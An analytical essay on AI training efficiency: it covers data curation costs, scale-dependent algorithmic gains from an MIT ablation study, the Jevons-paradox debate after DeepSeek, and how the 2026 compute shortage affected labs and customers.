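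*Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that training on a carefully selected fifth of the problems was faster by a factor of 1.85 on the AIME 2024 maths competition and 1.66 on AIME 2025. But problems that suit one model may not suit another. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found that, for the model they tested, problems that least engaged the parts involved in reasoning worked better than those that most engaged them, the opposite of what they had expected.

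### What curation costs

Finding a good data filter takes a lot of compute, even when applying it takes little. Li and colleagues estimate that all their experiments took 1.2 million H100-hours. At the speed of their benchmark runs, the final model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, needed about 69,000 of those hours, or 6%. For a model with under a billion parameters, *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports about 6,800 GPU-hours for curation and 38,600 for training.

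A better data filter can use more compute than it saves. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) counted the compute used to select fine-tuning data and found that many of the more powerful methods were almost never the best use of compute. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) concludes that compute-intensive selection only makes sense before a large enough training run.

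For example, running a 1-billion-parameter model over all 240 trillion tokens in the DataComp-LM pool would take:

2 × 10^9 × (240 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is over four times the compute Li and colleagues used to train their largest model, but only 0.1% of a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Rewriting text involves a similar compute tradeoff. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100-hours. An earlier project, which used a much larger model, took about 352,000 H100-hours to produce 400 billion. At the training speed in DataComp-LM, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the 486 billion tokens once would take about 13,000 H100-hours. Producing the text therefore takes slightly more compute than training that model on it, but only about a tenth as much as training a model ten times larger.

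### Does scarcity drive curation?

Labs with plenty of compute also work hard on their data. The study by Mizrahi and colleagues came from Apple, and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset includes 1.9 trillion rewritten tokens. *It's All Training* says that many frontier labs build private synthetic datasets. These labs can spread the cost of this work over larger training runs, and they run out of good text sooner. Scarce compute gives smaller labs a reason to curate data, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason the field does.

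Smaller labs can still make useful discoveries about data. Li and colleagues compared ten curation methods and found that scores from models trained for 26 H100-hours correlated at 0.84 with scores from models trained for 3,700 H100-hours. At 240 hours, the correlation was 0.96. A chip shortage should therefore slow research on data less than research on methods that only show their value at scale. However, if the best strictness for a filter changes with compute, a lab cannot simply copy that setting from a small experiment.

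No public experiment has tested these gains at frontier scale. The largest DataComp-LM run used about 10^23 FLOP, roughly 5,000 times less than a frontier run. At a similar scale, Mizrahi and colleagues found that the DCLM classifier raised MMLU from 54.6 to 63.1, but raised the average over ten tests only from 63.3 to 64.8. If the best filter keeps getting less strict as compute grows, its advantage over no filter must eventually shrink. Strict filtering would then help labs with little compute more than frontier labs, which would have to get more of their gains from synthetic text and better reinforcement-learning problems.

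## The MIT ablation study: whether efficiency gains depend on scale

Strict data filters save less compute as training runs grow, while some changes to a model's design save more. If most efficiency gains are like these design changes, a lab that is short of chips also benefits less from better methods, so those methods make up for less of the shortage.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this at MIT by trying to reconstruct a decade of efficiency gains from individual innovations. They started from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. That paper fitted a formula to 231 models:

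prediction error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

Effective parameters and effective data are the real quantities multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with the model's release date. Efficiency therefore depends only on the date, so a method from 2022 saves the same proportion of compute whatever the model's size. The paper warned that this might be wrong. None of its models showed a direct saving as large as 10,000-fold.

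### Gains that grow with compute

To drop this assumption, Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute instead of a single number:

gain at compute C = C ÷ (compute the new method needs to match the old method at C)

A scale-independent improvement gives the same gain at every C, while the gain from a scale-dependent one changes with C and, in the cases that matter most here, increases as C increases.

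The difference comes from how quickly error falls as compute increases. For a given method, it roughly follows:

error = floor + A × compute^−α

The floor, about 1.9 in these experiments, exists because nobody can predict text perfectly. If two methods have the same exponent α, the better one needs the same fraction of the other's compute at every scale, but if the new method has a larger exponent, its advantage grows as scale increases.

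### Removing one improvement at a time

The MIT researchers trained a model with only 3.6 million parameters. It was a Transformer, the attention-based design from 2017 that underlies nearly all current language models. The researchers then replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

| Improvement | Gain on its own |
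|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling the numbers inside the model) before each step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A newer optimiser, the rule for updating parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67× |
| A newer way to encode the order of the tokens (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17× |
| A newer schedule for the size of each update | under 1.05× |

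The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they imply that a modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as an early one when both use the same optimiser, but in a direct comparison it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Researchers have tuned the modern design around its parts, so removing one probably does extra harm and makes that part look more valuable than it is.

The same thing happened in a longer comparison with the LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, while the separate gains implied a factor of 21.7. Since the later refinements contributed a factor of only 1.33, the switch from the LSTM to an early Transformer must account for a factor of about 6.

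Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for changes they had not tested: twofold for mixture-of-experts models, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the combined gain to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Two changes that matter more at scale

The 7.9-fold advantage over the LSTM comes from a very small Transformer run of about 10^15 FLOP. When the researchers trained larger models and set a harder target, the advantage grew to 29-fold. The error above the floor fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so to match a Transformer:

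LSTM compute ∝ (Transformer compute)^(0.093 ÷ 0.067) ≈ (Transformer compute)^1.39

Each time the Transformer's compute grows 10-fold, the LSTM's must grow about 24-fold to keep up, so the gap widens 2.4-fold. Early and modern Transformers have similar scaling exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, so the gains from the refinements between them depend little on scale.

The other scale-dependent change was how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With 10 times the compute, a developer following their rule would use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. According to the MIT formula, the benefit of switching to the Chinchilla rule grows with scale. The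 switch cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and about 18 at 10^24. This assumes that developers followed the older rule, which is uncertain for many models.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total, counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
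| Rebalancing size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total gain of 3,360-fold is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000-fold, but the annual rates are fairly close. Over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, they average 2.1-fold and 2.5-fold a year, respectively.

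### What a compute limit would block

Developers with large budgets have gained far more from better methods than those with small budgets, according to these results. At 10^16 FLOP, the innovations together may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would bring over ten years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy, chips or regulation, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. They also share Josephson's concern that limits would make scale-dependent methods harder to discover.

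The measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Suppose a lab trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer design every year, with about four times as much compute each time, and discovers nothing new. The model's efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases. But the model is always twice as efficient as an ordinary dense Transformer, so that comparison shows no growth.

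The choice of reference also changes how harmful a compute shortage appears. If a lab loses half its compute, its effective compute falls by a factor of 2.6 (2^1.39) when measured against LSTMs but by only 2 when measured against Transformers, although the lab gets the same model either way. The scale-dependence of past innovations therefore doesn't make a shortage more damaging in itself. It does mean some of the historical growth in efficiency came from growth in compute, so a forecaster who multiplies the two growth rates may count the same progress twice.

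A compute shortage could still delay efficiency gains from future innovations. Suppose a new method doubles efficiency at today's scale and would raise it fivefold in a run 100 times larger. A shortage that postpones the larger run also postpones the extra gain.

### Progress at a fixed scale

A lab whose compute stops growing can improve only as fast as methods improve at its existing scale. One source of evidence on that rate is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a set error as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses the competition's records and an older baseline to estimate that efficiency grew about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, excluding gains from better data. The gains were similar for models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which supports the finding that most small improvements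 do not depend on scale.

The MIT experiments imply nearly the same rate, 1.58-fold a year at 10^18 FLOP, but the match is partly luck. The MIT figure includes the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, while the speedrun began with a Transformer. From 2019 to 2023, the period both cover, the speedrun data imply a 6.8-fold gain and the MIT experiments only 2.9-fold. Some speedrun tricks may work only at one model size, but Gundlach also thinks the MIT study missed some innovations.

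Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports a test that included better data. Patel and Han combined public model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. The newest data alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest design alone by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The separate gains would multiply to 44-fold, so these improvements also seem to overlap.

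Other figures for small models are higher. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms have cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 since the model's release in 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year.

These rates affect how long a compute shortage would delay progress. In the earlier example, efficiency grew 3-fold a year, and cutting compute growth from 4-fold to 2-fold delayed a 12-fold gain in effective compute by about five months. If efficiency grows only 1.6-fold a year, the gain takes 16 months without the shortage and 26 months with it, so the delay doubles to about ten months. At 2.5-fold, the delay is still under six months. The lower rate makes compute limits much more important, even if they have no effect on research.

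However, researchers may be able to do more at a fixed scale than they have in the past. They expected compute to keep growing, so they had good reason to favour methods that work well in large models. Under a lasting limit, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve models of the size they can train.

### How far the extrapolation holds

The largest Transformer in the MIT scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the researchers had to extend the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents cause large errors in the estimate. Changing the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the result measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, changes the total efficiency gain from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold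 or as much as 35,860-fold.

The finding that most of the gain comes from scale-dependent changes is more robust, since it held under all of these adjustments. However, researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments may also have understated the gap, because the models read only 128 tokens at a time and Transformers probably have a larger advantage on longer inputs.

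The 352-fold gain is also hypothetical, since it compares the Transformer with an enormous LSTM that nobody was likely to train. An LSTM processes tokens one at a time, so it cannot make good use of chips that do many calculations at once.

The MIT study may even understate the role of scale, because it treats the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which this gain grew with compute. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOP, so the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

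Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, mainly by reviewing earlier papers. Josephson's argument that the largest advances needed scale is based on this study. Sanderson and colleagues attribute a 20-fold to 50-fold gain to the Transformer and a 7-fold to 11-fold gain to mixture-of-experts, and classify both as compute-dependent. Rotary position encoding and layer normalisation, which they classify as compute-independent, each give a gain of about 1.7-fold. Josephson guesses that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

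The study's own experiments give weaker support. Sanderson and colleagues tested several methods on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means that the method needed more compute than the baseline:

| Method | Type, according to the study | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
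| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both of the above plus FlashAttention, which speeds up attention | Compute-independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The compute-dependent methods improved with model size, as expected, but never beat the baseline on this measure. Their figures for the larger model may be too low, because both methods finished with a lower error than the baseline, which should mean a gain of at least 1 under the study's definition. Surprisingly, the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, these methods would help small labs much more than frontier labs. But the runs stopped after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps needed for full training, which may explain some of the difference.

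The speedrun supports Sanderson and colleagues' view that models would keep improving even if compute stopped growing. But a lab can adopt layer normalisation only once, and we can't tell from past improvements that work at any scale how many more there are to find.

None of these experiments covers post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. This is a serious omission, because Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought about a tenfold gain on some benchmarks. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes. DeepSeek had difficulty with small models while developing R1, which fits this view. But nobody has published a curve for reinforcement learning like the one for Transformers and LSTMs.

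### How fast efficiency is improving

The original 22,000-fold estimate may also be wrong for a reason unrelated to scale. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that labs decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If labs with better methods use less data, the fitted formula will underestimate the effect of data and overestimate the effect of time.

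There is some evidence of this bias. In controlled experiments, the exponent for data is about 0.37, but the formula fitted to past models gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the effect of time divided by the effect of data, so if the experimental exponent is correct, the estimate is about nine times too high. Efficiency would then double about every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two exponents could differ for other reasons. The estimated rate could also be too low if labs with better methods use more data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could be estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on which labs used more data.

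Researchers can avoid fitting such a formula by comparing the training compute of pairs of models with similar abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this method and found that the compute needed for a given ability fell by between 2-fold and 400-fold a year. A single pair can give absurd results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that drop repeated every month, it would amount to a 244-million-fold improvement in a year.

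| Source | Efficiency growth per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Pre-training methods, as compute grows |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 2.7× | Pre-training, including better data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× from a fitted model, 10× from pairs | Benchmark performance |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× (range 2× to 50×) | All training, including post-training |
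| MIRI | 16× to 60× | Catching up with existing capabilities |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold for efficiency gains, from a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, all with the compute needed halving every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they don't measure the same thing. One comes from prediction error in published models, another from the falling price of using open models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

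The higher estimates probably include gains from better data and post-training, along with some from distillation. Researchers understate the compute distillation requires when they leave out the compute used by the teacher model.

Scale-dependent efficiency gains cannot explain all recent progress. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which should not have happened if efficiency rose only when training runs got larger. Epoch AI thinks better data is a more likely explanation. Better data may keep improving models even if the largest training runs stay the same size, but labs still need compute to generate and test that data.

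## From the DeepSeek price shock to the compute shortage of 2026

Nvidia's share price fell 17% on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the biggest one-day loss for any American company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Fortune (2025) reported that Broadcom, which also designs AI chips, fell more than 19%, TSMC's American shares more than 15% and ASML nearly 8%.

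Investors had several reasons to sell, including new competition for American AI companies. But competition between model developers by itself does little harm to the firms that sell chips to all of them, so the size of the suppliers' losses suggests that many investors expected labs with more efficient methods to buy fewer chips.

### Spending and rental prices

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. For 2026, Fortune reported plans to spend about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total, up to about $740 billion, is 1.8 times the 2025 figure. Not all of this spending is for AI, but the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025, so chip sales did not collapse.

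Renting chips also became more expensive, even for the oldest chips, which should have lost value fastest if efficient models had reduced demand. The rent for an H100 rose about 30% between November 2025 and the following spring because customers could not get newer chips, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents rose 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200 and 120% for the newer B200 from January to late October 2026. The six-year-old A100 also cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

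Rental prices rose unevenly. The spot price of an hour on a B200 fell from $6.11 on 30 May to $4.22 three weeks later, according to finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026). In November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* reports that some multi-year rents for Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30% to 40% in a few weeks, and that at one chip-contract trading event, 59% of participants wanted to sell and only 23% to buy. But hourly B200 rents fell only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November and, having earlier risen 120%, were still about twice their January level.

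Efficient models were probably not the main reason for November's surplus. Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026), a repost of market commentary, attributes the surplus to new American export rules, which made it harder for data centres in Southeast Asia to rent chips to Chinese customers, so their operators put the chips up for sale. The source is weak, but it cites the Financial Times and the explanation fits the timing. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports that the main rental indices stayed fairly stable, which may mean some companies had too many chips while others still wanted more.

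The prediction of lower chip demand was therefore wrong for 2025 and most of 2026. It doesn't follow that efficient models raised demand.

### The rebound effect

Cheaper AI can raise or lower the demand for compute, depending on how buyers respond. Economists measure their response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for each token threefold, and competition cuts the price threefold as well. If the elasticity is the same at every price:

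change in use = 3^elasticity
change in compute = 3^elasticity ÷ 3

If each token needs a third as much compute and its price falls by the same proportion, then with an elasticity of 1.5, use rises about 5.2-fold and total demand for compute rises about 1.7-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, use rises only 1.7-fold and demand for compute falls by 42%. With an elasticity of exactly 1, demand for compute stays the same.

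The increase in use is called the rebound effect. If it is large enough to raise total consumption of the resource, economists call it backfire or the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons observed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the paradox in response to the claim that DeepSeek's methods would reduce demand for compute.

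This calculation assumes that compute is the seller's only cost. If compute makes up half the cost, a threefold saving in compute cuts the price by only a third. At an elasticity of 1.5, use then rises 1.8-fold and demand for compute falls by 39%, so an elasticity above 1 may not be enough for backfire.

Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI as a whole. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) collects estimates for cloud computing, and *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) measures one for language models. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports 1.42, but that figure comes from a simulation, so it shows only what the model's assumptions imply. The table applies the measured figures to a threefold saving.

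| Market | Elasticity | Change in compute demand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud, 2013 | 1.2 | 1.25× | Hull and Sattath |
| Cloud virtual machines, recent | 0.63 to 0.94 | 0.67× to 0.94× | Hull and Sattath |
| Cloud spot and on-demand, recent | about 0.5 | 0.58× | Hull and Sattath |
| Companies hosting the same open model, 2025 | 1.11 | 1.13× | Demirer and colleagues |

The last figure probably overstates how much total use rises when AI gets cheaper. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and measured how use of each host changed with its price. A customer who switches to a cheaper host increases that host's use without changing total use. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run,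 though it may appear over several years as firms find more uses for AI.

Their data also show customers moving to better models, a response these elasticities don't capture. The price of a model at GPT-4's level fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price customers paid per token hardly changed because of these moves. A customer who moves to a better model may use no more tokens but considerably more compute.

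*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that demand was inelastic overall, because businesses with important tasks paid high prices for the best models. But use of cheap, efficient models rose sharply as their prices fell, and people gave them longer inputs and ran them more often.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for reasoning models has no natural limit, since more computation keeps producing better answers. But buyers have limited budgets. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget by April, mainly on coding tools, and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. For an employee who always reaches a fixed cap, the elasticity of demand is exactly 1, so if the price of tokens falls to a third, the employee uses three times as many, with no change in compute. World Journal also reports that total spending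 on AI stalled in late 2026, partly because use had not kept pace with falling token prices.

### Did efficiency cause the boom?

Soon after the sell-off, Epoch AI argued that better algorithms would raise spending on compute, but it did not rely on the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total use of it. Most studies of modern energy markets find that the rebound in demand after efficiency gains is too weak to raise total energy use. The effect also varies by market. More efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it, while more efficient cars mostly save fuel.

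Epoch AI instead gave two reasons specific to AI. Better algorithms let a lab train a stronger model on the same chips, which makes large training runs more attractive. And if AI can replace human workers, businesses will move money from wages to AI as it gets cheaper. Wages and other labour income make up about 60% of US GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so spending on compute could in principle grow a hundredfold before it matched labour income.

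Its main evidence is that spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era, while the compute needed to reach a given level of pre-training performance fell by a factor of about three each year. This refutes the claim that efficiency always reduces spending. But spending might have grown for other reasons, and nobody knows how much labs would have spent if algorithms had not improved.

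The history of ordinary computers supports both sides. As the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, computing infrastructure took a growing share of GDP until 2000, when it reached about 1%, and a shrinking share after that. Epoch AI thinks the share fell because many computing products eventually saturate their markets. Few people want a second smartphone, however cheap it is. If AI stalled at the level of chatbots, better algorithms would eventually reduce spending on compute. Epoch AI doesn't expect this to happen, because it thinks AI will take over more kinds of work.

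New products seem to explain much of the recent demand. Weekly tokens on OpenRouter quadrupled between January and March 2026. With an elasticity of 1.1, prices would have had to fall about 3.5-fold in those three months to cause this, but chip rents were rising. A more likely cause is the spread of AI agents, which call a model many times to complete one task. The analyst Vlad Galabov makes this point in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), and says the argument that efficient models will reduce compute needs is not holding. Efficiency may still have raised demand indirectly, since agents would be too expensive for many tasks if each call cost what it did in 2023.

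Supply shortages also pushed up prices. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle tripled their combined capital spending between 2024 and 2026, while about 50 of the largest hardware suppliers raised theirs by only half. TSMC needs two to three years to build a factory, and suppliers worry about being left with idle factories. Problems with power and planning permission also delayed some data centres.

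Higher capital spending therefore partly reflects more expensive hardware. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, for example, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 in August 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. Fear of a shortage also created some of the demand. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that some companies signed contracts for more capacity than they needed. By December, several were trying to resell it.

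### Why the leading labs want efficiency too

The investors who sold Nvidia shares were thinking mainly about the access effect, the help that efficiency gives to labs with few chips. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), a paper on methods that need less data, distinguishes the access effect from the performance effect, which benefits every lab.

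Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, applied the same idea to compute. Their model combines better algorithms with cheaper hardware:

compute = money × operations per dollar
performance = a function of compute that improves as algorithms improve

For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 (the access effect). A lab with $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a much better classifier (the performance effect).

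Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. Both budgets stay flat, both labs use the same methods, and efficiency grows threefold a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level of effective compute when efficiency has grown tenfold:

time = log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

By then, the leader's effective compute has also grown tenfold, so the follower is as far behind as before. The follower falls further behind if the leader's budget grows faster. The table uses the fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute and the 2.3-fold growth in DeepSeek's largest runs:

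| Growth in compute per year | Time for follower to reach leader's present level | Leader's advantage in effective compute by then |
|---|---|---|
| Neither grows | 2.1 years | 10× |
| Leader 5×, follower none | 2.1 years | about 290× |
| Leader 5×, follower 2.3× | 1.2 years | about 25× |

Pilz and colleagues conclude that labs with the most compute will usually reach new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread. According to Epoch AI, many of DeepSeek's techniques also work in larger models, so they should help the leading labs too. This is a good reason to doubt that efficient methods would make those labs buy fewer chips.

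Followers do catch up when extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a lab with a hundred times the compute gains almost nothing there. Rapidly diminishing returns have a similar effect. A follower can also use capabilities it did not develop, by downloading an open-weight model, distilling a stronger one, or hiring people who know how a rival's methods work. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI found that frontier capabilities reached open models small enough for a personal computer in less than a year, much faster than the 2.1 years in the example, which leaves out these shortcuts.

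The leaders also increasingly keep their best methods secret, which helps them stay ahead because followers may not get the same efficiency gains. The same improvement can also be worth more to a large company. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a system that raises user engagement by 5%, which brings in more money for a firm with more users. In direct competition, such as trading or litigation, being even slightly better can be worth a lot.

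### GPT-5: less training compute, better results

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. If it had done this for GPT-5, pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

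OpenAI could hardly have spared the compute for the larger run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimates that it would have occupied about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. The article also gives an estimate that inference took 44% of OpenAI's compute, so the two would have left about 6% for experiments and everything else. Even GPT-4.5 was too large to train on any one of OpenAI's clusters. Glenn K. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes the company's chief system architect saying that OpenAI had to spread the training over several.

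A cheaper method had also become available. Until late 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made extra post-training unusually valuable. Epoch AI illustrates this with rough costs:

| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
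| With reasoning techniques, same performance | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 on tasks such as coding and search with a smaller training run. GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people, and You thinks OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-4.5 also cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 10 times as much for output. OpenAI might have chosen a smaller model for GPT-5 even with plenty of chips.

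Still, a shortage of compute probably limited GPT-5 somewhat. The obvious way to get a stronger model was to apply the new techniques to one as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have required more experiments than OpenAI had the time or compute to run, and perhaps more post-training data. More chips would have helped with the experiments, but not necessarily with the data.

GPT-5 is also poor evidence that labs can do without growth in compute. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Labs also could not keep expanding post-training for long while using so little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training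 compute would match it after eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Rationing in 2026

By spring 2026, the shortage was affecting customers. In March, OpenAI shut its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for other uses, though Broadband Breakfast says it only scaled Sora back. Anthropic began limiting use of its models at busy times the same month, and its service was down for about 30 minutes a day in April. Subscribers to its coding agent, Claude Code, complained that they hit usage caps sooner than expected. GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers for its coding tool.

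According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), Anthropic's attempts to save compute also accidentally made Claude Code worse at least three times, and one of these problems took over a month to fix.

These measures slowed products much more than capabilities. Closing Sora took a service away from its users but freed compute that could go to more important models. Usage caps can protect research, because serving every customer would leave a lab with fewer chips for experiments. But a lab that turns customers away also has less money for its next data centre.

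In May, Anthropic agreed to lease more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity from SpaceX, a competitor, in a deal worth up to $45 billion. According to Second Thoughts, SpaceX's AI company could not make full use of its first Colossus data centre. The shortage therefore moved chips from a lab with weaker models to one at the frontier, which may have sped up frontier progress a little. Anthropic also asked Meta for capacity, but Meta decided to keep its chips.

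Disputes over research compute are better evidence that the shortage slowed capabilities. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrode the formal compute allocation to support projects he thought were important. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, was reportedly frustrated that long-term research got too little compute.

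This evidence comes partly from unnamed sources and doesn't show how much progress Google lost. The project that received Shazeer's compute may have been more useful, and OpenAI gained an experienced researcher. But if labs cut long-term research first, the harm will not show up in this year's models. It might appear several years later, when labs lack methods that nobody had the chips to test.

The shortage did more obvious harm to smaller developers. Cloud companies used to rent them clusters without a long commitment, but now often require multi-year contracts with up to 30% paid upfront. One startup in the Y Combinator programme could not find a suitable contract for just 120 GPUs for two months.

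Higher rents also weaken the access effect. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose 60% in the year to October 2026. If efficiency grew threefold over the same period, the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell only 1.9-fold. At that rate, a follower with a fixed dollar budget and a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 3.7 years to reach the leader's present level, instead of 2.1. Rents are unlikely to rise by 60% every year, but measured in doublings, even one such year cancels more than a third of that year's efficiency gain.

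## A forecast of AI progress if compute growth slows

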